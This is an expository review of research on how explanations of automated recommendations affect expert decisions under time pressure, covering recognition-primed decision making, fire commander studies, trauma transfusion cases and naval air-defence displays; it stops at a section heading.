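# How explanations of automated recommendations shape expert decisions under time pressure

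## Experts, time pressure and explained recommendations

Decision-support software recommends an answer, but a person makes the final choice. Increasingly, the screen also shows a short explanation of how the software reached its answer. Researchers have studied these explanations in medicine, aviation, naval command and the control of uninhabited vehicles, and they disagree about how explanations affect experienced people who have very little time. The question is difficult partly because experienced people in a hurry often recognise the situation and act on the first workable option, without comparing alternatives.

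In a hypothetical case, a trauma physician in an emergency department has about a minute to decide whether to start a transfusion for a motorcyclist who has crashed. The patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is 86, heart rate is 112 and haemoglobin is 9.6 grams per decilitre. Ultrasound shows free fluid in the abdomen that is probably blood. A screen shows a recommendation to transfuse and the reason for it. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, a 2026 review, cites studies of real models that predict who will need blood. Most of those studies predict need from early data and do not measure how well the models work in real time.

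### Three ways to decide

A decision strategy is the procedure by which a person gets from information to a choice. The physician has at least three available.

She may recognise the type of patient. Grey skin, a quick pulse and a high-speed crash match many bleeding patients she has treated, so she thinks of the usual action, giving blood. If something bothers her, she uses mental simulation, imagining the transfusion and looking for the point where it would go wrong. Psychologists call this sequence recognition-primed decision (RPD), a term from research on fire commanders. Marsden, Kellett and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, heard much the same from ten senior air-ambulance physicians. One said that much of the assessment happened in the first few seconds, and that the formal examination then tested the gut reaction.

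Satisficing means examining options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. The physician considers a litre of salt solution but rejects it because it would dilute the patient's remaining blood. The physician then considers red cells and plasma, finds nothing wrong with them and stops, without asking whether another option would be better. RPD includes satisficing, and recognition gives the expert a good option to start with. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), describes how an expert who finds a flaw she cannot easily fix moves on to the next most plausible option.

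To optimise, she would compare every option on survival, side effects, use of scarce stock and whatever else matters, and choose the best. Traditional theories of decision making treat this as the proper way to choose. But she has only a minute, and comparing four options on five attributes takes twenty judgements before she weighs the attributes against one another.

### Who counts as an expert

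Seniority is a poor test of skilled intuition. Kahneman, known for studying biased judgement, and Klein, known for studying impressive experts, agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must offer cues that are reliably linked to outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Feeling certain is also a poor test, because people can feel certain about intuitions that have no skill behind them.

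Drawing on a review by James Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein list test pilots and livestock judges among the occupations where expertise develops, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those where experienced people do poorly. Physicians appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that someone is skilled at some parts of a job but has little skill at others.

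Marsden and colleagues interviewed physicians who had practised continuously as consultants for at least five years and who taught or published on bleeding. They could describe the signs of haemorrhage in detail but were much vaguer about when to give blood, except in the most extreme cases. They often never learned how their patients fared after handover. "Are we actually getting it right or not? I'd love to know," one said. On Kahneman and Klein's test, these doctors are probably expert at spotting a bleeding patient but less clearly expert at judging who benefits from blood. An explanation could be redundant for the first judgement but useful for the second.

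Few studies can apply that test strictly. Field researchers mostly ask people's colleagues who the experts are. This is weaker evidence than a measured record of results, but it at least separates very good practitioners from those who have only been in the job a long time.

### Two kinds of time pressure

A deadline is a fixed moment after which an answer no longer counts, with no penalty for thinking until then. The physician faces one if, whatever she decides, the surgeon will take the patient to the operating theatre in a minute. A countdown clock in an experiment also sets a deadline.

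Time pressure can also arise without a deadline, when each further minute makes the result somewhat worse. *When time is money* (1996) calls this opportunity-cost time pressure and points out that people can then go wrong by deciding too late as well as too soon. Participants in its two experiments generally adapted to the pressure, but their expected earnings were still lower when the goal was to put accuracy first than when it was to save effort.

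The risk of death from bleeding rises as treatment is delayed, though the size of the increase is hard to estimate. In *Every Minute Counts*, Meyer, Vincent and colleagues (2017) analysed 680 patients at 12 North American trauma centres. Each extra minute between the call for massive-transfusion supplies and the arrival of the first cooler of blood was associated with 5 percent higher odds of death, after adjustment for injuries and condition on arrival. At the study's 24-hour death rate of 14.7 percent, that is about 0.6 percentage points per minute. *Time to early resuscitative intervention association with mortality in trauma patients*, which used 1,504 matched patients and a broader measure of delay, found 2 percent higher odds per minute.

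Neither study assigned patients to longer or shorter waits at random, and the raw death rate can be higher among patients who waited less. In *Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival*, 12 of the 22 patients who received blood within 15 minutes died, compared with 9 of the 38 who waited more than an hour, because the sickest patients get blood soonest. The 5 percent in Meyer and colleagues concerns delivery. The time from the patient's arrival to the call for blood, which is closer to the physician's own judgement, showed no statistically significant link with death after the same adjustment.

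If a delay in deciding harms the patient as much as an equal delay in delivery, ten seconds spent reading a screen would add about a tenth of a percentage point to this patient's risk. That increase is small, but it applies to every patient, including those for whom the physician would have decided correctly anyway. Under a deadline with time to spare, the same ten seconds do no harm. Results from experiments with a countdown clock therefore don't automatically apply to a bleeding patient.

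### What the physician might see

The recommendation reads "Transfuse now". The explanation below it could take any of these forms.

| Form of explanation | Text on the physician's screen |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted features | Systolic pressure 86: +4. Haemoglobin 9.6: +4. Free fluid in abdomen: +3. |
| Similar past cases | Three closest past patients: two needed massive transfusion, one did not. |
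| Rule | Transfuse if two or more apply: penetrating injury; systolic pressure 90 or below; heart rate above 120; free fluid on ultrasound. This patient: two. |
| Counterfactual | With a haemoglobin of 12 and no free fluid, the advice would be to hold off. |
| Projected outcome | Blood now: systolic pressure about 100 in ten minutes. No blood: about 65. |
| Confidence figure | Probability that this patient needs blood: 78%. |

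Two of these lines are based on scores that clinicians use to predict massive transfusion, usually defined as ten or more units of red cells within 24 hours. The weights come from the Trauma Associated Severe Hemorrhage score, as given in *Maxillofacial and neck trauma*. The rule is adapted from the Assessment of Blood Consumption score, whose four yes-or-no items appear in *Pre-hospital assessment of trauma associated severe hemorrhage (phTASH)*. The other figures are made up.

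Machine-learning models rarely have such simple points, so designers compute the weights afterwards. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, used a common method called SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for the model's output. Participants saw the shares as bars, marked positive for inputs that favoured the prediction and negative for those against it. As similar cases, they saw the three nearest examples in the training data, with the model's prediction for each. A physician shown similar cases this way would learn about the model, but she would need the patients' actual outcomes to learn about bleeding.

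Feature weights and counterfactuals give different information about a recommendation. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that would change the decision if they changed, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. A feature with a large weight may not be enough on its own. Suppose the system recommends blood at seven points or more, and the motorcyclist has eleven. Haemoglobin is one of his two heaviest features, but a normal haemoglobin would remove four points and leave seven, so the system would still recommend blood. Removing the fluid alone would leave eight. The total falls to four and the recommendation changes only when both are normal, which is why the counterfactual in the table names two conditions.

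Clinicians prefer some of these forms to others, though their preferences are weak evidence of what helps them decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19 physicians about support for transfusion decisions. Seventeen wanted to see the recommended intervention, 15 wanted the patient's probability of receiving it, 15 wanted the patient information behind the model's output, and three wanted to know how well the model performed. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred a decision tree, a branching set of rules, to a probability chart or a counterfactual.

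### Three levels of transparency

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, sort the same material by amount. They speak of transparency: how much information a system shows about its aims, reasoning and projected outcomes. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed relied on one scheme, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed it at the US Army Research Laboratory, with three levels:

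- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. On the physician's screen: "Goal: systolic pressure above 90. Transfuse now."
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that shaped it. Weighted features, similar cases, rules and counterfactuals all belong here.
- Level 3 covers what the system projects: likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty around both. A projected outcome belongs here, and a confidence figure fits more loosely.

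The levels do not have to be added in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, a person may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, levels 1 and 3, to make a good enough decision. The physician would then read "Transfuse now" and "systolic pressure about 100 in ten minutes", without any reasons. They offer this as an example, not a finding. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) report in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that experimenters studying uninhabited vehicles typically show level 1, then levels 1 and 2, then all three. This design cannot test the suggestion because it never shows levels 1 and 3 without level 2. Researchers also differ over which information belongs to which level, so "high transparency" can refer to quite different screens in different studies.

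### Misuse, disuse and the acceptance rate

Misuse is accepting wrong advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. If the motorcyclist's pressure is low because of a spinal injury and he has lost little blood, a physician who transfuses on the system's recommendation misuses it. Disuse occurs if he is bleeding heavily and she overrides the recommendation and waits. Chen and colleagues also include cases in which a person overrides a wrong recommendation but replaces it with another wrong decision. The obvious protection is verification, which means checking a recommendation against the underlying information before accepting it, in this case the monitor, the ultrasound and the patient.

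Many studies report how often people accept advice, but a high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean good decisions. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the choice is always between giving blood and not giving it. A physician who accepts every recommendation has an acceptance rate of 100 percent and makes 20 mistakes. A colleague who accepts the 80 correct recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones has a rate of 80 percent and makes no mistakes. Someone who accepts 80 percent of the recommendations at random has the same rate as the colleague but can expect 32 mistakes, 16 from accepting wrong recommendations (misuse) and 16 from rejecting correct ones (disuse).

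A system's reliability also makes its acceptance rate harder to interpret. People reasonably check a system less when it has usually been right, so they accept its advice more often and, as Gegoff and colleagues note, are more likely to miss its rare errors. People may also agree with advice that did not influence them. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians' final answers matched a correct recommendation on the screen 132 times, but in 88 of those cases they had chosen the answer before the recommendation appeared. To distinguish good use of advice from mere agreement, a study needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, and preferably a record of what the person would have done without it.

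### Four views of what an explanation does

Researchers have defended four views of how explanations affect a physician's decisions. An explanation may direct her to the cues and patterns that matter, so that she recognises the situation faster or more accurately. It may make the recommendation easier to check, so that she catches wrong advice she would otherwise have accepted. It may mainly persuade her, making her more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Or the recommendation itself may be the problem, in which case she would do better with only the evidence for and against each option.

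## Deciding by recognition

Each of the four views assumes something about how experts decide without advice. The most detailed account is the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which Gary Klein and two colleagues developed in 1985 from interviews with American fire commanders. The US Army, which was looking for better ways to build decision aids, paid for the interviews.

### What recognition supplies

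One commander answered a call to a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke from the front, but in the basement he found a fire climbing the laundry chute. He recognised a vertical-shaft fire at an early stage. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, use this case to show the four products of recognition:

- **Cues:** he knew what to look for next, which was how far up the shaft the fire had spread.
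- **Expectancies:** he believed his crews could get above the fire in time.
- **Goals:** putting the fire out looked achievable.
- **Typical action:** he sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors.

The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof and realised that the fire had reached the top floor and spread along the corridor. This changed all four products of recognition. His goal was now to get people out, and the front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, became the main escape route. He expected the fire to spread too fast for him to be sure of getting everyone out, so he called a second alarm and started a search. Everyone got out, although the fire gutted the building.

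Expectancies are useful partly because their failure can warn an expert that something is wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) suggests that he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

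### Three variants of the model

In the simplest variant, the expert recognises the situation and takes the usual action. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, thinks this variant is probably the most common. He still counts it as a decision because someone with less experience might reasonably have done something else.

In the second variant, the expert is unsure what is happening and tries to build a story that explains the facts. If several stories compete, the expert judges which is the most plausible. In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed into Israeli-held airspace. He was prepared to believe that it was lost, until it seemed about to land and then turned away to the west. He tried to imagine an honest pilot doing that, could not, and concluded that the flight was hostile. He ordered his fighters to force it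 down. It was a lost passenger flight, and more than 100 people died. People who cannot think of an innocent explanation may take that as evidence of guilt, even though there may be one they have failed to imagine.

In the third variant, the situation is clear and the expert checks the action by mental simulation. A rescue commander reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside. His crew called for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool, but he noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He spent a few seconds imagining his crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how they would support the man's back. After running through it at least twice and finding no problem, he gave the order, and the plan worked.

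### Repair, reject or act

In the longest example in Klein and colleagues' report, a commander tried to repair flawed options and rejected those he could not fix. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. Attaching it from behind would strain her back, so he rejected the harness. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same problem, and he found no other way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he remembered the belts firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. These buckle easily from behind, and he ordered one less than a minute after he arrived.

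In the model, the expert satisfices by asking whether an option will work and taking the first one that does. The commander settled on the ladder belt without looking for a fifth option. Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing in 1955, had not explained how people could find a workable option without searching through many. Klein attributes this to recognition. The commanders judged each option by imagining carrying it out, rather than by testing it against separate standards for safety, speed and so on, as some other models of satisficing assume.

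The rescue shows a risk of satisficing. Ladder belts are made for large firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better. He hadn't thought of it because fire crews no longer saw ropes as rescue tools. He had mentally simulated fastening the belt but overlooked its size, and he stopped looking for alternatives once the belt seemed workable.

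### The fire commander study

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, most of them fires, chosen because they had been difficult or unusual. Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went through it, asking what the officer had known at each point and what else he could have done.

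The researchers counted a decision point wherever another course of action had been available, even if the officer had not thought of it. Officers often could not name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes suggested something themselves. The researchers identified 156 decision points this way and classified each by how the officer had arrived at his action.

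Officers relied on recognition at 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 percent. In all but three of these, they matched the situation to a general type. In the other three, a particular memory mattered. One commander, for instance, saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Officers compared options at 18 points, just under 12 percent, and had to invent something new at the remaining 11. The researchers also had a category for choosing among options that somebody else supplied, but no decisions fell into it, so the model is based on decisions made without outside recommendations.

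Even when commanders compared options, they did so briefly. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He could use what was left of the stairs or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Nobody worked through all the advantages and disadvantages. Klein and colleagues had expected commanders to compare two options at a time, and had considered even that hypothesis radical.

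The exception was a huge fire at an oil pumping station, which took about a week to contain. The local firefighters had never seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," their commander said. Of the 22 decision points there, eight involved comparing options and four involved inventing one. At all the other incidents combined, officers compared options at only ten of 134 decision points. This fits the idea that recognition depends on experience, but the decisions at the pumping station were also slower and mostly made in groups, so inexperience may not be the only reason.

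### Recognition in other settings

Later studies found recognition less often. *Decision Making in Action* brings together the results for several groups:

| People studied | Decision points | Share using recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urban fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
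| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The fall from 80 to 58 percent among experienced fire commanders is mostly due to which decisions each study counted. The first included trivial decisions, while the second, which compared 12 experts with 12 novices, used only unusual command decisions. A little over half is therefore a better estimate than "over 80 percent" of how often commanders rely on recognition when a decision is hard. The second study's shares may be somewhat low, though, because its coders counted a decision as a comparison if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly.

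The experts used recognition more than the novices, as the model predicts, but the gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance with so few decisions. The tank platoon leaders, who were in their first ten days of training, used recognition least often, but they also faced different decisions, so that comparison is rough.

The design engineers relied on recognition for 60 percent of their difficult decisions even though they were not under time pressure. Time pressure may encourage people to decide by recognition, but it evidently isn't necessary. People may also do so to save effort, since effort-accuracy theory holds that they trade accuracy against the effort of deciding.

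How often experts rely on recognition also depends on the type of decision. The wildfire commanders used it for 56 percent of their decisions about fighting the fire but for only 39 percent of organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

The result was more extreme in naval air defence. Kaempf and colleagues studied real incidents aboard US Navy cruisers equipped with Aegis, a combined radar and missile system, and Klein reports that the commanding officers and their tactical action officers compared options less than 5 percent of the time. In a related task analysis, Kaempf's group examined how these officers used information to work out what was happening. The officers handled 87 percent of it by matching events to earlier experience and 12 percent by building a new story.

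### The quality of first moves

According to Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that the first option experienced people consider is a plausible one. Interviews with commanders cannot test this well, because nobody knows how the options they rejected or didn't notice would have turned out. Chess allows a better test because strong players can judge every legal move.

Klein and three colleagues showed four difficult chess positions to each of 16 skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned. Panels of grandmasters had already awarded points to the moves they considered playable. Of the 124 legal moves, 20 had earned points (16 percent), compared with 41 of the 64 first moves (64 percent). The players' first moves were therefore much better than chance. But 23 of them had earned no points, so a skilled player who always stopped at the first idea would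 often have played a poor move in these positions.

Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and compared the first move each player proposed with the one they finally chose. *Intuition in chess*, a 2023 study of world-class players, summarises their finding that stronger players proposed better first moves, but that players at all levels tended to improve on their first moves in complex positions. Such first moves are hardly snap judgements, since the 2023 study adds that they usually follow a period in which the player gets to know the position. In two earlier studies, this period lasted between two and three minutes on average.

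A defender of the model can accept most of this. Klein claims that the first option is usually workable, and he expects people to evaluate it when they have time. Commanders at many fires also don't have five minutes to think. Chess players face a deadline too, but a commander who takes that long may lose the building. This reply is fair for fires, but the chess result still counts against general advice to trust the first workable idea, because even strong players gain by looking for a better one when they can spare the time.

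Extra time may help the strongest players less. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players and found that time pressure did not lower the quality of the strongest players' moves, while weaker players did better with more time. Players' first ideas were also better on average than their second and third.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 players whose average rating was below 2,000, well short of grandmaster level. Players had 15 seconds to give a first move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to choose the best. They kept their first move in 37 percent of cases. There was no statistically significant difference between experts' ratings of the first moves and the later ones.

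Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliably effective only at higher levels of skill. This result is less damaging to RPD than it may look, because a player gains little by generating second and third ideas if they are no better than the first. But there was no evidence that these players' first ideas were better than their later ones, and someone who doesn't know chess might also produce equally mediocre options in any order.

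### Can commanders report how they decided?

The fire commander study relied on officers' memories, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. When an officer said he had acted "immediately", the researchers recorded a time of under a minute. They mostly inferred the degree of time pressure from the timeline. They did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. Their report gives the number of comparisons as 18 in its tables and 16 in its discussion.

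Even people who remember a decision accurately might not be able to report how they made it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their behaviour. A commander who weighed two options in a second, without noticing, would sincerely report that he had considered only one. Someone who tells a smooth story after a successful rescue may also leave out their hesitation.

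Klein and colleagues addressed some of these concerns. They asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at each moment, rather than simply why they acted. They also probed first for deliberation and turned to other descriptions only when they found none, so any pressure from the interviewer should have produced more reports of comparison. Officers firmly resisted suggestions that they had deliberated. In a later study, two coders agreed on classifications between 87 and 94 percent of the time, which makes the classification more dependable but doesn't show that the officers' accounts were accurate.

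Klein argues in *Decision Making in Action* that nobody can prove that unconscious comparison is not happening, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think it is. This is only a partial answer, because RPD is itself a positive claim about what happens in a commander's head and needs evidence that does not depend on the commander's own account. The 1988 report made a weaker claim, presenting its interviews as a source of hypotheses.

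### Evidence from helmet cameras

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, put head-mounted cameras on 23 British incident commanders at 33 incidents. This is a form of process tracing, which means inferring a strategy from what people look at, say or click while they decide. The researchers classified the commanders' activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Within 24 hours, they replayed the footage to each commander and asked what they had been thinking.

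In 27 of the 33 incidents, fire commanders went straight from assessment to action, without the planning that British fire service guidance assumed would come in between. The average incident contained about 41 spells of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than six of planning. The pattern was much the same whether or not time was short, although the groups compared were small.

This supports the interviews on an important point, since action usually followed assessment without any visible comparison of options. But two other results fit RPD less well. The commanders showed little sign of anticipating how the situation would develop, which mental simulation and expectancies are supposed to help them do. Commanders with more years in their current role were also no more likely to go straight from assessment to action, although recognition should improve with experience.

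Cohen-Hatton and colleagues say that either recognition or habit could explain the pattern. A commander acting from habit might see flames at a window and order a hose because they have done so many times before. Recognition, as Klein describes it, would also give the commander a goal and an expectation. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing the situation so that the usual action no longer serves the goal. A commander acting from habit should tend to give the usual order anyway, while one who has recognised the situation should hold back.

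Naturalistic researchers reply that the simplest variant of RPD involves no mental simulation, and that a few seconds of silent imagining would leave little trace on film. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also point out that commanders differed so little in how often they went straight to action that a link with experience would have been hard to find. Both points are reasonable, but the first limits what the footage can test. If action without planning counts as a simple match and action after planning counts as another variant, counting how often each occurs cannot refute the model.

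Training can change this pattern. FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, describes a follow-up project that taught experienced commanders a rapid mental checklist. After thinking of an action, they were to consider their goal, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. Rob Honey, one of the researchers, said that a fairly short period of training had a marked effect on how commanders decided. With the checklist, commanders still use recognition to come up with an action, but they are also prompted to evaluate it, which was rare in the footage.

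### Recognition as a probability

Klein's model is a flow chart, and it does not specify how close a match has to be. Shane Mueller's Bayesian recognitional decision model (2009) makes the recognition step more exact. It draws on theories of memory and combines the evidence about the current situation, how common each type of situation is, and how reliable the source of the information is. Its core is Bayes' rule:

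P(type | cues) = P(cues | type) × P(type) ÷ the sum of P(cues | type) × P(type) over all types

P(type | cues) is the probability that the situation is of a certain type, given the cues the expert observes. P(type) is how common that type is, and P(cues | type) is how often it produces these cues.

Made-up figures can illustrate the case of the officer in the hot, quiet house. Suppose the fire is where it appears to be in 95 percent of such calls, and something else is going on in the other 5 percent. Heat, quiet and a hose that has no effect occur together in 2 percent of the ordinary fires but in 40 percent of the others. Multiplying how common each kind of call is by how often it produces these signs gives 0.019 for an ordinary fire and 0.020 for something else. The probability that something is wrong has therefore risen from 5 percent to just over 50 percent, and the officer has good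 reason to leave without knowing what it is.

The same equation accounts for the reliability of a report. At a plastics factory, firefighters told their commander that the roof felt spongy, a sign of fire directly below. He went up to feel it himself, because any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced. Suppose the chance of fire under the roof is 10 percent, and that both a veteran and a novice would report a spongy roof 90 percent of the time when there is a fire. If the veteran also reports one 5 percent of the time when there is no fire, and the novice 60 percent of the time, then the veteran's report raises the probability of fire to 67 percent, while the novice's raises it to only 14 percent.

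The equation covers only part of RPD. It measures how strongly the cues point to a type of situation, but it leaves out the step where the expert imagines an action and looks for flaws in it. It also needs a list of possible situation types. The officer in the house had not thought of a basement fire, so the calculation works for him only because the list includes "something else".

Lee Roy Beach's image theory, also in *Decision Making in Action*, is separate from RPD but has a formal rule for rejecting options that resembles the step at which a commander discards a flawed plan. The decision maker lists the option's conflicts with her principles, goals or existing plans, weights each by its importance and adds them up. If the total passes a threshold, she rejects the option. Advantages do not enter the sum, so being quick or cheap cannot make up for a serious conflict. Under this rule, the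 danger to the woman on the highway sign and to the crew would have been enough to reject the harness, however familiar the crew were with it.

### When intuition deserves trust

The fire commander interviews and the British footage don't establish that an expert's recognition is correct, because both studies were about how people decided and neither measured how well. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that many definitions of expertise also require superior performance that the person can reproduce.

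Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and a chance to learn it, help fill this gap. Bayes' rule shows why both are necessary. In a regular environment, different types of situation produce different cues. If they all produced the same cues, P(cues | type) would be the same for every type, and nobody could use the cues to tell the types apart. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where a skilled player can learn which bets are good and still lose many hands.

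The chance to learn brings the expert's sense of these probabilities close to the real ones. Feedback has to be quick and clear, but it can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

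Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well for some judgements. When water reaches the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, so a commander soon learns whether he has aimed at the right place, and he gets this feedback many times in his career. The trauma physicians who never heard what became of their patients had no comparable feedback. Even at a fire, feedback mostly concerns what the commander did, so he rarely finds out that an option he never considered would have worked better. The commander at the highway sign learned about the rope only because the belt failed.

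Klein thinks recognition suits experienced people who are short of time, when conditions keep changing and goals are unclear. He recommends comparing options when people must justify the choice to others, settle a dispute, do a lot of calculation or find the best option. In *Decision Making in Action* he gives the example of an officer predicting what an enemy will do. The officer needs to find the worst thing the enemy could do, and may deceive himself if he settles on the first plausible action.

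An expert can also lose the chance to learn. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues note that British fire services were attending fewer incidents each year and expected the decline to continue. Commanders would then have fewer chances to learn what a typical fire looks like and to find out that they had misread one.

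## The case for explanations that show cues and patterns

If experts decide by recognising a situation, they need to see the cues they recognise it by. People who hold this view want explanations to show the raw cues in context, including odd readings that a summary would drop. They argue that an expert who gets only an answer, or data with the noise smoothed out, has little to recognise the situation by or check the answer against.

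Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues at length for explanations that show cues and patterns, drawing mostly on older research on automation. In one example, expert weather forecasters refused to use a computer's metrics because they were "too smooth". The metrics showed the main trends but left out the noise, which Simkute argues helps experts see which cues to watch and which to doubt.

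The trauma physician's screen could have the same fault. Suppose it shows the motorcyclist's average systolic pressure over the last ten minutes, 86. A trace of those ten minutes might show that the pressure fell to 70, rose after he received some fluid and is now falling again. A physician who has treated many bleeding patients might recognise that pattern at once, but can't see it from the average.

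The forecasters' refusal shows what they preferred, but not that they forecast better without the metrics. Simkute also cites a study in which experienced nurses who relied on their own judgement spotted unusual cases better than novices who followed a checklist. The two groups differed in experience as well as method, so the checklist may not be why the novices did worse.

### Committing early, then testing

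The view also draws on data/frame theory, Klein and colleagues' account of how people make sense of a situation. A frame is a person's initial idea of what is going on. As Simkute describes the theory, people do best when they recognise a frame early and commit to it while still testing it against the data. They may add detail to the frame, question it or replace it.

The physician's frame might be "this man is bleeding into his abdomen". She would then expect cold skin, a quick pulse and blood pressure that keeps falling. If his skin were warm and his pulse slow, she would have reason to doubt the frame and might switch to another, such as a spinal injury that has lowered his blood pressure. The fire commander at the apartment building also changed frames when he saw smoke coming from under the roof.

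Committing early to a frame makes sense, even though it sounds like jumping to conclusions. Someone without a frame doesn't know which of the many readings matter and has no expectations against which a reading would seem strange.

A finished answer can interrupt this process because the machine supplies the frame. If the physician reads "Transfuse now" before she has examined the patient, she hasn't picked out the cues herself or formed any expectations. She can accept or reject the advice, but she is poorly prepared to notice that something doesn't fit. Simkute cites Klein and colleagues' warning that "spoon-feeding" experts with interpretations can frustrate and demotivate them.

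*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory of sensemaking, organisational theorist Karl Weick's. It proposes but does not test the idea that explanations do harm when they arrive before people have had a chance to reflect on a model's prediction. If so, the timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, many clinicians had chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared. They already had a frame, so the recommendation came too late to supply one.

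### The Navy's display for air defence

The US Navy built a system on similar ideas in the 1990s. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the work to two disasters. The commander of the USS Stark held his fire because he did not think an approaching aircraft was a threat, and members of his crew died in the attack that followed. The commander of the USS Vincennes fired at an approaching aircraft that turned out to be an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board.

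The Vincennes crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's recordings later showed that it was climbing. The displays did not show the aircraft's earlier altitudes, so an officer had to remember a previous number and compare it with the current one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

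The designers in the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme knew from the task analysis by Kaempf's group that naval officers usually match events to earlier experience and sometimes build a story about them, so they made displays to support both. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes six displays for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

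| Display | What it showed | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track history | A contact's height, speed, course and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own | Recognition |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing whether each of eight readings fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Feature matching |
| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest useful time for each | Carrying out the usual response |
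| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the system's assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Story building |
| Track summary | Current readings and the system's assessment: threat or non-threat | Quick reference |
| Priority list and alerts | Contacts in order of urgency | Keeping track of several contacts |

With the track history, the officer did not have to remember what an aircraft had done. A line on a graph showed at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing and whether it was close enough to launch a weapon. During testing, one commanding officer heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at this display and immediately understood why.

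The "basis for assessment" display was for contacts that didn't match a familiar pattern. To accept that an aircraft was a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption on the screen could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to check.

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish status displays, which show what is happening and why, from command displays, which show only what to do. They wanted mostly status displays. Officers who tried early versions asked to see the raw data before deciding whether to fire, so the designers made it available for every contact.

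### What eight crews did with it

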